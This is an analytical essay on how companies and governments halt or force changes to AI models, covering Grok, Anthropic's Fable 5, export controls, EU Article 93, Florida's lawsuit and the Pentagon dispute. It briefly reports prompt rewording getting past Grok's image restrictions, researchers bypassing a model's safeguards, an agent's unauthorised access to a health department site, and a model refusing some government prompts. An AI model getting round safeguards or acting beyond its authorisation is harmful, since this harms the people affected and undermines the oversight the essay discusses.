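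This is the clearest case of a private company threatening to halt an AI product unless it was changed. Apple made a demand, rejected fixes it thought inadequate and dropped the threat once it was satisfied. It also rejected a version of Grok after approving X, which got xAI to do more than it had first offered. Indonesia, by contrast, restored access to Grok based on a letter and planned to test the safeguards afterwards.

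Apple's private threat also makes it harder to tell what the Asian blocks achieved. The Next Web attributes the series of limits xAI announced that month to the threat, including the limit on editing images of real people. Public reports do not date Apple's demands, so it is unclear which limits came before them. But the threat probably worried xAI more than losing Malaysia did, because it covered iPhone users in many countries.

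The fix was incomplete. NBC News found that rewording a prompt could get past some of the restrictions. In late January, Reuters reporters still got sexualised images from most of their prompts, though Apple may not have approved the final version by then. Apple may have accepted too weak a fix, or tested the app with blunter prompts than a determined user would try.

Apple reviews the iPhone app, but Grok generates images on servers that xAI controls. xAI can change the model or its filters there without sending Apple a new version, so an approval can soon be out of date. If Apple's rules stopped someone from making an image in the app, that person could try Grok's website.

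9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* notes that Apple made no announcement while this was going on. Privacy may have made it easier for xAI to give way, but it also prevented anyone else from comparing what Apple demanded with what xAI fixed. Apple also enforces its rules unevenly. In April, the Office of Senator Ossoff's *Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps* (2026) cited an investigation that had found dozens of apps in Apple's and Google's stores that could undress people in photographs. If competitors' apps with the same fault remain on sale, a developer has some reason to doubt that Apple will remove its app, and less reason to think the demand is fair.

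### How much hosts and developers depend on each other

A cloud host has the most power over a developer that uses no other host, and few leading developers now rely on a single one. Google, Meta and SpaceX run their models largely on computers they control, so no single outside host could stop Gemini or Grok. Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider until January 2025, but OpenAI has since signed large contracts with several of Microsoft's competitors.

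Anthropic's position is better documented because it filed a prospectus in October 2026 for a planned public share sale. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, explains that Anthropic rents computing power mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and also from SpaceX. Its software spreads work across four kinds of chip on the different clouds, but this took "years of significant investment" to build, and many smaller companies could not do the same.

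The table lists Anthropic's planned spending alongside each host's other interests. The Amazon, Google and Microsoft figures come from a draft of Anthropic's prospectus described in Parekh's newsletter *AI* (2026), and the SpaceX figure comes from the published prospectus.

| Host | Anthropic's planned spending | Invests in Anthropic | Offers competing AI products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $111 billion | Yes | Yes |
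| Amazon | $110 billion | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | $31 billion | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | No investment reported | Yes |

According to *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), Anthropic owes much of this money regardless of how much computing it uses. Leaving a host that makes unwelcome demands would therefore be expensive. The hosts would also lose a great deal if Anthropic left, though they could probably find other customers for the computers while chips are scarce.

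Nobody has published a figure for how long Anthropic would need to replace a major host. Civitai expected to do it within days and Parler took about a month, but both needed far fewer computers. Anthropic's software can move work between clouds, but not onto chips that another customer is already using. Some of Anthropic's future capacity also depends on suppliers getting loans, buildings or permits. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the arrangements that carry such conditions, or that can still be terminated, at $213.8 billion and finds that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of it after September 2027. SpaceX could leave months before then.

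Losing one host might still not stop a faulty model. Kahn reports that in the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, and $2.4 billion on serving customers. If the chips are reasonably interchangeable, the company could lose half its capacity and still serve every customer by cutting back on research. The model that worried the host would keep running on other hosts, while work on its successors, and perhaps on repairs, slowed down.

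Several cloud hosts would have to act together to stop a model like Claude by withdrawing their computers. But they compete, and each would gain customers by staying while the others withdrew. A competition regulator might also see a joint refusal as an illegal boycott.

The hosts' investments don't let them order a repair either. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its strategic business partners are the main holders of a class of shares that generally carry no votes. A company controlled by Anthropic's founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. An investor such as Amazon can complain to Anthropic's managers, who may listen carefully, but it cannot replace them if they disagree.

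### Why Amazon went to officials

Amazon was the developer's host, investor and competitor when it told officials in June 2026 that its researchers had bypassed some of Fable 5's safeguards. Axios asked why Amazon would do so much damage to a company it had invested in so heavily. Amazon has not explained its reasons.

Rivalry is a possible motive, since Amazon sells its own AI models, but Amazon stood to lose far more from a lasting crisis at Anthropic than it was likely to gain from customers switching to those models. Fortune (2026) put Amazon's stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion on paper, based on a valuation from February. By June, investors valued Anthropic at two and a half times the February figure, and the company was planning a share sale.

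Amazon may have been worried about its responsibility. It sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud, so if Fable 5 had helped someone carry out a serious attack, customers and officials would have asked what Amazon knew. Nolan cites reports that Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with officials himself, which suggests Amazon took the finding seriously, even though most outside experts later thought it minor.

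Officials may also have asked for Amazon's opinion, as Politico's source said. Amazon told reporters that governments often seek its counsel on security risks and that it keeps those conversations private, which is consistent with this account but does not confirm it. Because Amazon sells cloud services to many federal agencies, it would find it hard to refuse such a request or to leave out an awkward result.

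The last two explanations are compatible and more convincing than rivalry. Amazon could have tested the model because officials asked, found something that alarmed its researchers and passed it on without expecting a shutdown the next day. But the only evidence that officials asked is one anonymous source, so Amazon may have acted on its own.

Amazon would have struggled to fix the problem by threatening to stop hosting Anthropic. If Amazon had cut off the model, Anthropic could have moved at least some of the traffic to other clouds, so Amazon would have lost heavily and removed only part of the danger. A government order applied to every host at once. The government also took the blame, and Amazon kept its customer.

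Amazon never switched anything off, but its report led Anthropic to eventually add a classifier aimed at the behaviour Amazon had described. It is not known whether Amazon had asked Anthropic for this fix before calling officials. If Amazon had asked and Anthropic had refused, the episode would be a good example of a host getting its way by bringing in a more powerful party that could impose a halt. If Amazon had not asked, it was simply a source of information.

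### Clouds as a regulator's intermediaries

Lennart Heim and his colleagues proposed making such reporting a regular duty for cloud companies in their 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud*. They compared these companies to banks, which have to identify their customers and report suspicious activity. Governments find a few large cloud companies easier to supervise than every developer that might rent computers from them.

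Cloud hosts would protect model weights from theft, tell the government, when necessary, which customers use large amounts of computing power, check what customers report about their work, and restrict or cut off customers who broke the rules.

Hosts could do some of this with information they already have. A host knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which gives a rough upper limit on how much computing a training run could have used. Patterns in power use and traffic between chips can help the host tell whether the customer is training a model or running one for users. These methods don't require reading the customer's data, and they could be particularly helpful for finding models that a developer never releases.

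However, a host can learn very little about a model's faults from how much computing the model took. Amazon's researchers found the weakness in Fable 5 by giving it prompts. To verify a repair, a host would need to test the model or examine its weights and training records, and the host's contract may forbid it from examining them. AWS, for example, promises not to access customers' content except to provide its services or obey the law.

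Developers have good commercial reasons to keep such limits. Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors its hosts may "gain insight" into its business that helps them compete with it. If regulators told these hosts to inspect unreleased models, the rule would give competitors a legal reason to look at each other's most valuable work. A government could partly avoid this by having the host collect only simple measurements and sending government testers to examine the model.

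Conflicts of interest could also distort what hosts report. A host that owns a large stake in a developer might keep quiet about a fault before a share sale, while a host losing customers to that developer might exaggerate one. Amazon had both kinds of interest in June. Clear rules on what hosts must report and penalties for omissions would help, as would letting the developer see and answer a report before officials act on it.

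Some developers would fall wholly or partly outside the arrangement. A company could split its work among several hosts so that no single one saw a large project, or rent computers in a country with no such rules. Heim and his colleagues acknowledge such problems and favour cooperation between countries. Google and SpaceX are harder to deal with because each would have to report on its own models, which removes much of the point of an intermediary.

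In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

Cloud companies can still cooperate with officials informally. AWS's standard agreement lets it end a contract immediately to comply with "requests of governmental entities", wording that does not appear to require a formal order. An official could therefore ask AWS to drop a small developer without publishing a reason, and the developer might have little chance to object. Heim and his colleagues wanted hosts to act under public rules, which would protect developers better.

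Anthropic is trying to depend less on the big cloud companies. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it will lease chips in data centres that other companies build and manage for it, paying $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Those companies could presumably still cut the power or end a lease, but they may know much less about Anthropic's models than Amazon does and have fewer people who can test them.

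## What the law allows a halting party to demand

A cloud host needs only a contract to stop a model, but an official needs a law. Laws often let officials forbid something without letting them say how a company should change its product. Licensing can give them that power, because when an activity is illegal without an official's permission, the official can set conditions for granting it. For example, a town can refuse a building permit until the plans include a second fire exit, even though it has no power to design the house.

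### The letter of 12 June

The US government took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline by imposing a licence requirement. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the export-control rules, which determine what companies need a licence to send abroad. BIS often changes these rules by publishing a proposal and inviting comments. It can also inform a single company by private letter that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has fairly regularly sent these "is informed" letters to firms that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, and the letters often precede wider public restrictions.

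The government has not released its letter to Anthropic, but Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains its legal structure, which has four steps:

1. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. He also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.
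2. He required a licence for access by any foreign national, anywhere in the world. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign nationals under this rule.
3. He treated two things as exports: sending either model out of the country, and releasing it to a foreign national inside the country, which export law calls a "deemed export".
4. From then on, Anthropic would break the law if it gave such people access without a licence, which only the department could grant.

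The fourth step gave the department its bargaining power. When Lutnick partly lifted the requirement on 26 June, he wrote that he had "determined that appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The export rules do not define an appropriate safeguard for an AI model, so Lutnick and Anthropic had to work out what would count, and Lutnick decided when the answer was good enough.

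The order's scope does not match its rationale well. The regulation concerns spies and soldiers from a few countries, but the order also covered a British nurse. Harvard Law Review calls this odd and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The department could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer would be unlikely to sign up under his own name, so a ban limited to a few countries would have been easy to evade.

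The statute requires officials to consult other agencies and notify the public before they identify an emerging technology for control. Four members of Congress asked Lutnick whether he had done this and, if not, what allowed him to skip it.

### Whether using a model is an export

The more basic dispute is over whether giving people access to Fable 5 counts as an export. Sending them the weights clearly would, because they would then have the technology itself, but users receive only the model's answers.

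Harvard Law Review argues that calling this a release of the model is a considerable stretch. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access that doesn't reveal the underlying technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

The department's best reply is probably to point to distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a huge number of questions. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese developers do this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, then giving access to the model slowly gives it away. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can work backwards from object code to source code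 with a lot of effort, yet the rules exclude object code from deemed exports.

Rozenshtein suggests a different theory, in which the export is the model's answer rather than the model itself. The rules define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks, so a working exploit written by Fable 5 might qualify as technology. This theory fits the danger better, but it would support a narrower order. If Anthropic's filters reliably blocked such answers, the government would have little left to control. Lutnick's letter also named the two models and did not mention particular answers.

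In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that the existing rules do not clearly cover such use. The bill isn't conclusive evidence, since legislators sometimes pass bills to settle a doubt, but together with the 2016 rule it makes the department's position on ordinary users look weak. Its position is much stronger on Anthropic's own foreign engineers, who may handle the weights.

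A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls a week later, which probably left a court with little to decide. Anthropic would have been unlikely to win quickly if it had sued, because Congress has exempted decisions under the export-control statute from the law normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company generally has to show instead that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

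A halt can therefore work even if its legal basis is doubtful. A developer that expects to win in court after a year still loses a year of revenue, and its managers risk criminal charges if they keep the model running and the halt turns out to be lawful.

### From one order to standing review

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up a gentler arrangement. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), tells agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

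- ask the government whether a model in development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- work with the government to choose those partners

The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. In Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*, a source says David Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for this wording. Others had wanted the testing to be mandatory. Trump had cancelled a stricter version of the order more than a week earlier, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness.

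The disclaimer applies only to the order's section on frontier models, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have by law. Those powers included export control, so Lutnick could use it against Anthropic without violating the order's text.

Agencies reportedly finished the framework in early August, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) says it was still unpublished in mid-October. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with other governments. The last point matters to bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5 before its release.

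Conner also wrote *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. He argues from the order of events that the framework is "voluntary" in name only. Two weeks after the government halted Anthropic's models, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced this as "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to launch the model broadly. Conner concludes that officials now decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it.

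According to the administration, companies take part by choice. In the order, Trump says his government refuses to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation", and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents it mainly as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep the country's lead in AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reads the order as stopping short of licensing, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to join. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) describes the order as voluntary in form but notes how extensive a system it sets up for reviewing models before release.

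The administration is right about the law, since a developer that stays out of the framework breaks none. Conner is more persuasive about how companies will behave. Developers now know that if they decline, the Commerce Department can send them a letter, and that such a letter can take a model offline within hours. But his evidence that this fear already influences developers comes mostly from one launch, and OpenAI may have had other reasons to cooperate, such as its government contracts.

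Developers would be better off in one respect under formal licensing. A licensing statute would normally set a standard, give officials a deadline and let a rejected applicant appeal. Under a secret voluntary framework, a developer may have to satisfy officials without any of these protections.

### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may make three kinds of request to developers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It may request that a developer comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documents and appointing a representative in Europe. It may request measures to reduce a systemic risk, meaning one that could affect the whole European market, if its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk. It may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw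 or recall the model.

If a developer refuses the Commission's request, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. During these talks, the developer of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to reduce the risk. The Commission can make these commitments legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

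Lutnick also traded permission for commitments when he withdrew the June controls, but the European version gives both sides more. The Commission gets promises it can enforce with a fine, without halting the model again. The developer gets a formal decision that the case is closed, whereas Lutnick kept the right to reconsider if circumstances changed. In the earlier bargaining model, the European decision should make the developer think a halt is less likely after it complies, so the developer should be willing to spend more on the fix. The assurance is limited, though, because Article 93 doesn't say when the Commission may reopen a case.

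Another article lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts, and demand access to the model through the developer's interface or, where needed, through its source code. The Commission can use these powers to check a repair, which Indonesia's ministry, for example, had no way to do when it accepted X's letter. It is unclear whether the Commission will have enough skilled staff to use this access.

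Article 93 still gives the Commission only partial control over which measures a developer takes. When a developer offers commitments, the developer drafts them and the Commission decides whether to accept. The Commission could instead name the measures it wants, but it would need to know which measures work. The test for a recall is also surprisingly loose, since a recall needs only to be "necessary and appropriate", whereas risk-reducing measures require serious and substantiated concern.

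These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, but developers of models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. There is no record yet for judging how the Commission will bargain.

### Florida's request to a court

In September 2026 Florida asked a judge to impose a condition that no statute sets out. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, had sued OpenAI and Altman in June in a state court in Highlands County. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that he accused the company of negligence, misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and creating a public nuisance. On 28 September he requested a temporary injunction, a court order that would apply while the lawsuit continued.

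Scribner (2026) explains in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT* that the state wants the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party. It also wants the court to keep minors off ChatGPT and limit the chatbot's human-like manner, including its use of "I". Stan (2026) adds in *Stop calling it safe* that the state wants OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent, and to stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep people engaged.

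Uthmeier's evidence includes the Hugging Face breach, attempted hacks of US government websites and an agent's unauthorised access to an Australian health department site. He also cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models behaved problematically. Most of the incidents examined so far are not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

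The demand about new models goes further than the national blocks on ChatGPT and Grok because it covers development as well as use. A model that OpenAI trained and never released would apparently need approved guardrails too. The demand would also have a third party, rather than OpenAI or the state, judge what is safe. That is sensible, since neither a county judge nor an attorney general's office can test a frontier model, but the demand doesn't specify who the third party would be or what it would test for. The phrase "safety guardrails" is also vague, and Florida's court rules require an injunction to describe in reasonable detail what it forbids.

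OpenAI had recently announced that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. The state uses this against the company, writing in its motion that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". A court-ordered pause would resemble one of Schelling's commitments, because OpenAI could not end it at will as it can its own pause. The company's spokesman replied that it wants policies that apply to the whole industry and "not just one company". The objection is reasonable, because an order against OpenAI alone would let its competitors carry on without the same guardrails.

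A federal judge returned the lawsuit to state court in September, after OpenAI's side had moved it to federal court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). No ruling on the injunction appears to have been reported since the motion. If Florida wins, Scribner expects that OpenAI could change ChatGPT nationwide, make a version for Florida or stop offering some services there. None of these options would satisfy the demand about new models, which OpenAI develops outside Florida. A higher court might well doubt that one state can control that work.

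### Threats without an order

Officials often get what they want without a rule or a lawsuit, by giving a speech, sending a warning or calling a company's lawyers. In *Agency Threats* (2011), the legal scholar Tim Wu argued that these informal threats suit a fast-changing industry, where officials know too little to write a good rule. A formal rule made too early may be wrong and is hard to undo, while doing nothing lets a harmful practice become established. Officials can drop a threat if it turns out to be mistaken, or turn it into a rule once they understand the problem. Wu thought threats much harder to justify in mature industries, where the facts are settled.

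Frontier AI fits Wu's description about as well as any industry could, because nobody in June 2026 could have written a lasting rule on how many jailbreaks a model is allowed to have.

Jerry Brito, a lawyer who studies technology policy, replied to Wu in *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law* (2014) that a threat lets an agency avoid the public comment and judicial review that come with a rule. If a company gives in, there is no decision for a court to examine, so the agency may obtain something it had no legal power to require. Wu sees uncertainty as a reason to use threats, but it worries Brito, because officials who know little may demand the wrong thing and never find out.

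The June events partly support both Wu and Brito. The threat let officials act on a new problem within a day, as Wu would hope. But the legal theory behind it was weak, no court ruled on it, and judging by the published evidence, the fix it produced has little safety value. Brito's objection looks stronger the longer the arrangement stays informal. Wu's defence relies on threats being a step towards a rule, and it is not obvious how an unpublished framework would lead to one.

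The Supreme Court set a limit on informal threats by officials in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. After a school shooting in 2018, she allegedly told executives of the insurance market Lloyd's that she would overlook some unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups. The National Rifle Association sued her. The justices unanimously held that, if the allegations were true, she had violated the First Amendment right to free speech. An official may criticise a group and try to persuade others to avoid it, but may not threaten enforcement to punish or suppress its views.

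Courts tell persuasion from coercion by looking at the official's words and tone, whether the official has power over the target, whether the target took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad consequences. By these tests, the calls to Anthropic on 12 June were plainly coercive. That alone does not make them unlawful under *Vullo*, because the Court was concerned with the suppression of speech. A demand to block requests for working cyberattacks has an obvious purpose other than silencing anyone, unlike a demand that a chatbot stop criticising the president.

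*Vullo* may matter most when officials pressure the companies that host a developer's systems. Vullo did not regulate the NRA and threatened its insurers instead. An official who disliked a developer's opinions could similarly pressure its cloud provider, whose standard contract may let it drop a customer at a government's request. The ruling forbids this if the aim is to punish the developer for its views. That aim is hard to prove when the conversation was private, and a developer that wins may still get no compensation. In 2025 an appeals court held that Vullo did not have to pay damages because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

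### The Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

A party with the power to halt a model won't necessarily use it to demand more safety. In early 2026, the Pentagon used a similar threat to press Anthropic to remove restrictions.

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The two sides traded emails and draft contract language for three months.

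On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders. He called their concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold "any veto power" over it. If Anthropic didn't accept all lawful uses of Claude by 5pm on 27 February, he would label the company a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, its partners and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions on lawful uses.

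Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the label and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even work unrelated to the military.

Anthropic's reasons were partly technical, since it didn't think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given what a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a use could be lawful and still harmful. Giving up these limits, it said, would contradict its founders' purpose in starting the company. Amodei offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

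The government mainly argues that the military answers to elected leaders and the law, and that a supplier should not get to add its own rules. Officials also said they could not trust Anthropic to keep its models sound. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government's position for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business. He objects to the uncertainty created when a supplier the military relies on keeps control over lawful uses. A commander planning an operation does have a real interest in knowing the software will work.

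The restrictions could hardly have had that effect by themselves. The district court found that they were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't enforce them through the software and couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used Claude. The government pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but that agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped resolve the problem.

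Two courts have since reached different results. As Anthropic (2026) explains in an appeal brief, the Pentagon had issued two designations under different statutes, so the company had to challenge them separately.

| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| What Anthropic challenged | Trump's directive, Hegseth's ban on contractors and the designation under a military procurement law | The designation under a government-wide supply-chain law |
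| Result | Mostly for Anthropic | For the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
| Main reason | The government had punished Anthropic for its criticism and given it no chance to respond first | The Pentagon had reasonable grounds to fear that Anthropic might alter Claude |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found violations of the First Amendment, the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of fair procedure, and the procurement law. She pointed to the government's conduct. Hegseth had proposed treating Anthropic as essential to national security days before calling it a threat. His department kept negotiating afterwards, telling the company the two sides were "very close". By the summer the government was discussing using Mythos for sensitive work. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes her conclusion that none of this fitted "a genuine fear that Anthropic is a saboteur".

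The appeals court found "ample support" for the other designation (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" to keep it from performing tasks the military considered necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). He left it to the defence secretary to balance the risks of new technology, and Judge Karen Henderson dissented (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic said it was considering whether to seek further review.

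Lin's reasoning seems stronger on the facts, because the government had conceded to her that Anthropic has no access to Claude once it is running in a national-security system. But a developer also trains the next version, and could in principle make it refuse certain military tasks. The majority's fear is about who has the authority to correct the model. The Pentagon could stop using Claude at any time, but it could not rule out changes it didn't want, and the court allowed it to treat that as a security risk.

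For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. Hegseth's wider ban on contractors was unlawful. The government's lawyers had already told the California court that the designation would not stop contractors from using Claude for work outside the department, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. A threat can therefore far exceed the legal power behind it, and the target may not learn this for months.

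Neither ruling says that the Pentagon was wrong to ask. Lin noted that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, so it may insist on all lawful uses and buy from someone else if a company refuses. The law did little to limit the demand, but it did limit how severely officials could punish the refusal and what they could punish it for.

The case also complicates the pattern among the national blocks, where developers tended to make the easy changes. Deleting two contract terms required no engineering, but Anthropic refused because of what the terms meant to it, and it accepted the loss of the Pentagon's business. Less than four months later, the Commerce Department was demanding that Anthropic make a model stricter.

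### Safeguards against arbitrary use

Most of the critics quoted above accept that a government may sometimes need to stop a dangerous model. Conner says another administration might have acted against Mythos in the same way. Amodei called for a power to block models and, in the same essay, asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Their proposals overlap a good deal, and Article 93 already contains versions of several of them. The table's EU column also draws on neighbouring articles of the Act.

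| Safeguard | The June 2026 order | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|
| Stated criteria | No published test for imposing or lifting it | Written grounds, though loose for a recall |
| Evidence | At first only a verbal description; none published | The Commission can test the model and demand documents |
| Notice | 90 minutes, by the account of a source at Anthropic | Normally at least ten working days to respond; less if urgent |
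| Appeal | Ordinary court review of agency decisions does not apply | The EU's courts |
| Equal treatment | One developer's models | The same duties for every developer of a comparable model |

The most detailed American list is in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office. The two Democrats and two Republicans who signed it asked Lutnick what would persuade him to lift the requirement, who would decide, and how long it would take. They also asked to see the technical evaluations, and asked whether officials had given Anthropic the facts and a chance to fix the problem before the order, and whether they had tested other companies' models against the same standard.

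Stated criteria would help the halting party as well as the developer. A company that knows the conditions for ending a halt has a reason to meet them, as OpenAI did when the Garante published its list. Criteria also make it harder for an official to add unrelated demands once a model is offline. Officials could publish the criteria and still keep their test prompts secret.

Notice is harder to guarantee, because ten working days is a long time if a jailbreak is spreading online and helping people attack hospitals. Conner suggests that Congress could let the executive restrict a model temporarily. A temporary order could take effect at once and lapse after, say, a week unless officials showed their evidence to a judge. Having to defend their evidence so soon would give officials some reason not to act on a weak report. They could do so even if the evidence were secret, since courts already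 review classified material in private.

An ordinary appeal would have helped little in June because the halt lasted only 18 days. Anthropic waited six months for Lin's final ruling on the Pentagon's actions, although she had temporarily blocked some of them in March. Conner also proposes letting Congress override a restriction, but Congress is rarely quick and may be just as political as the executive. A court with a short deadline looks more useful.

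Rozenshtein wants Congress to set the standards and the process if Washington intends to switch models on and off. Conner mentions two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. Until such a law passes, Just Security suggests that the Commerce Department take a smaller step that needs no legislation and publish guidance on what threat it was addressing, what would remove that threat, and whether other models might have the same weakness.

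A rule requiring officials to treat similar models equally would probably have changed the June events most. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests, stayed online. Under that rule, officials would have had to halt it too or explain what made Fable 5 more dangerous.
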